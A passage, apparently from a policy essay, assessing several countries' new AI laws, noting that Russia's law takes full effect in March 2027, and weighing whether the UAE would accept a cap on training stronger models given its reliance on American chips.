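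Several of the laws are also too new to judge. Russia's does not take full effect until March 2027, and much of it depends on regulations the government has yet to write. China's experience suggests that the final versions could differ a good deal from the first drafts.

The UAE is the most likely of the five to provide a second real test, because it has the money, the data centres and the ambition to train much stronger models. If it trained them and then faced a proposed cap, its response would be more informative than anything it has signed so far. But its chips come from the United States, so it might accept a cap more because of American pressure than because it fears what AI could tell its citizens.
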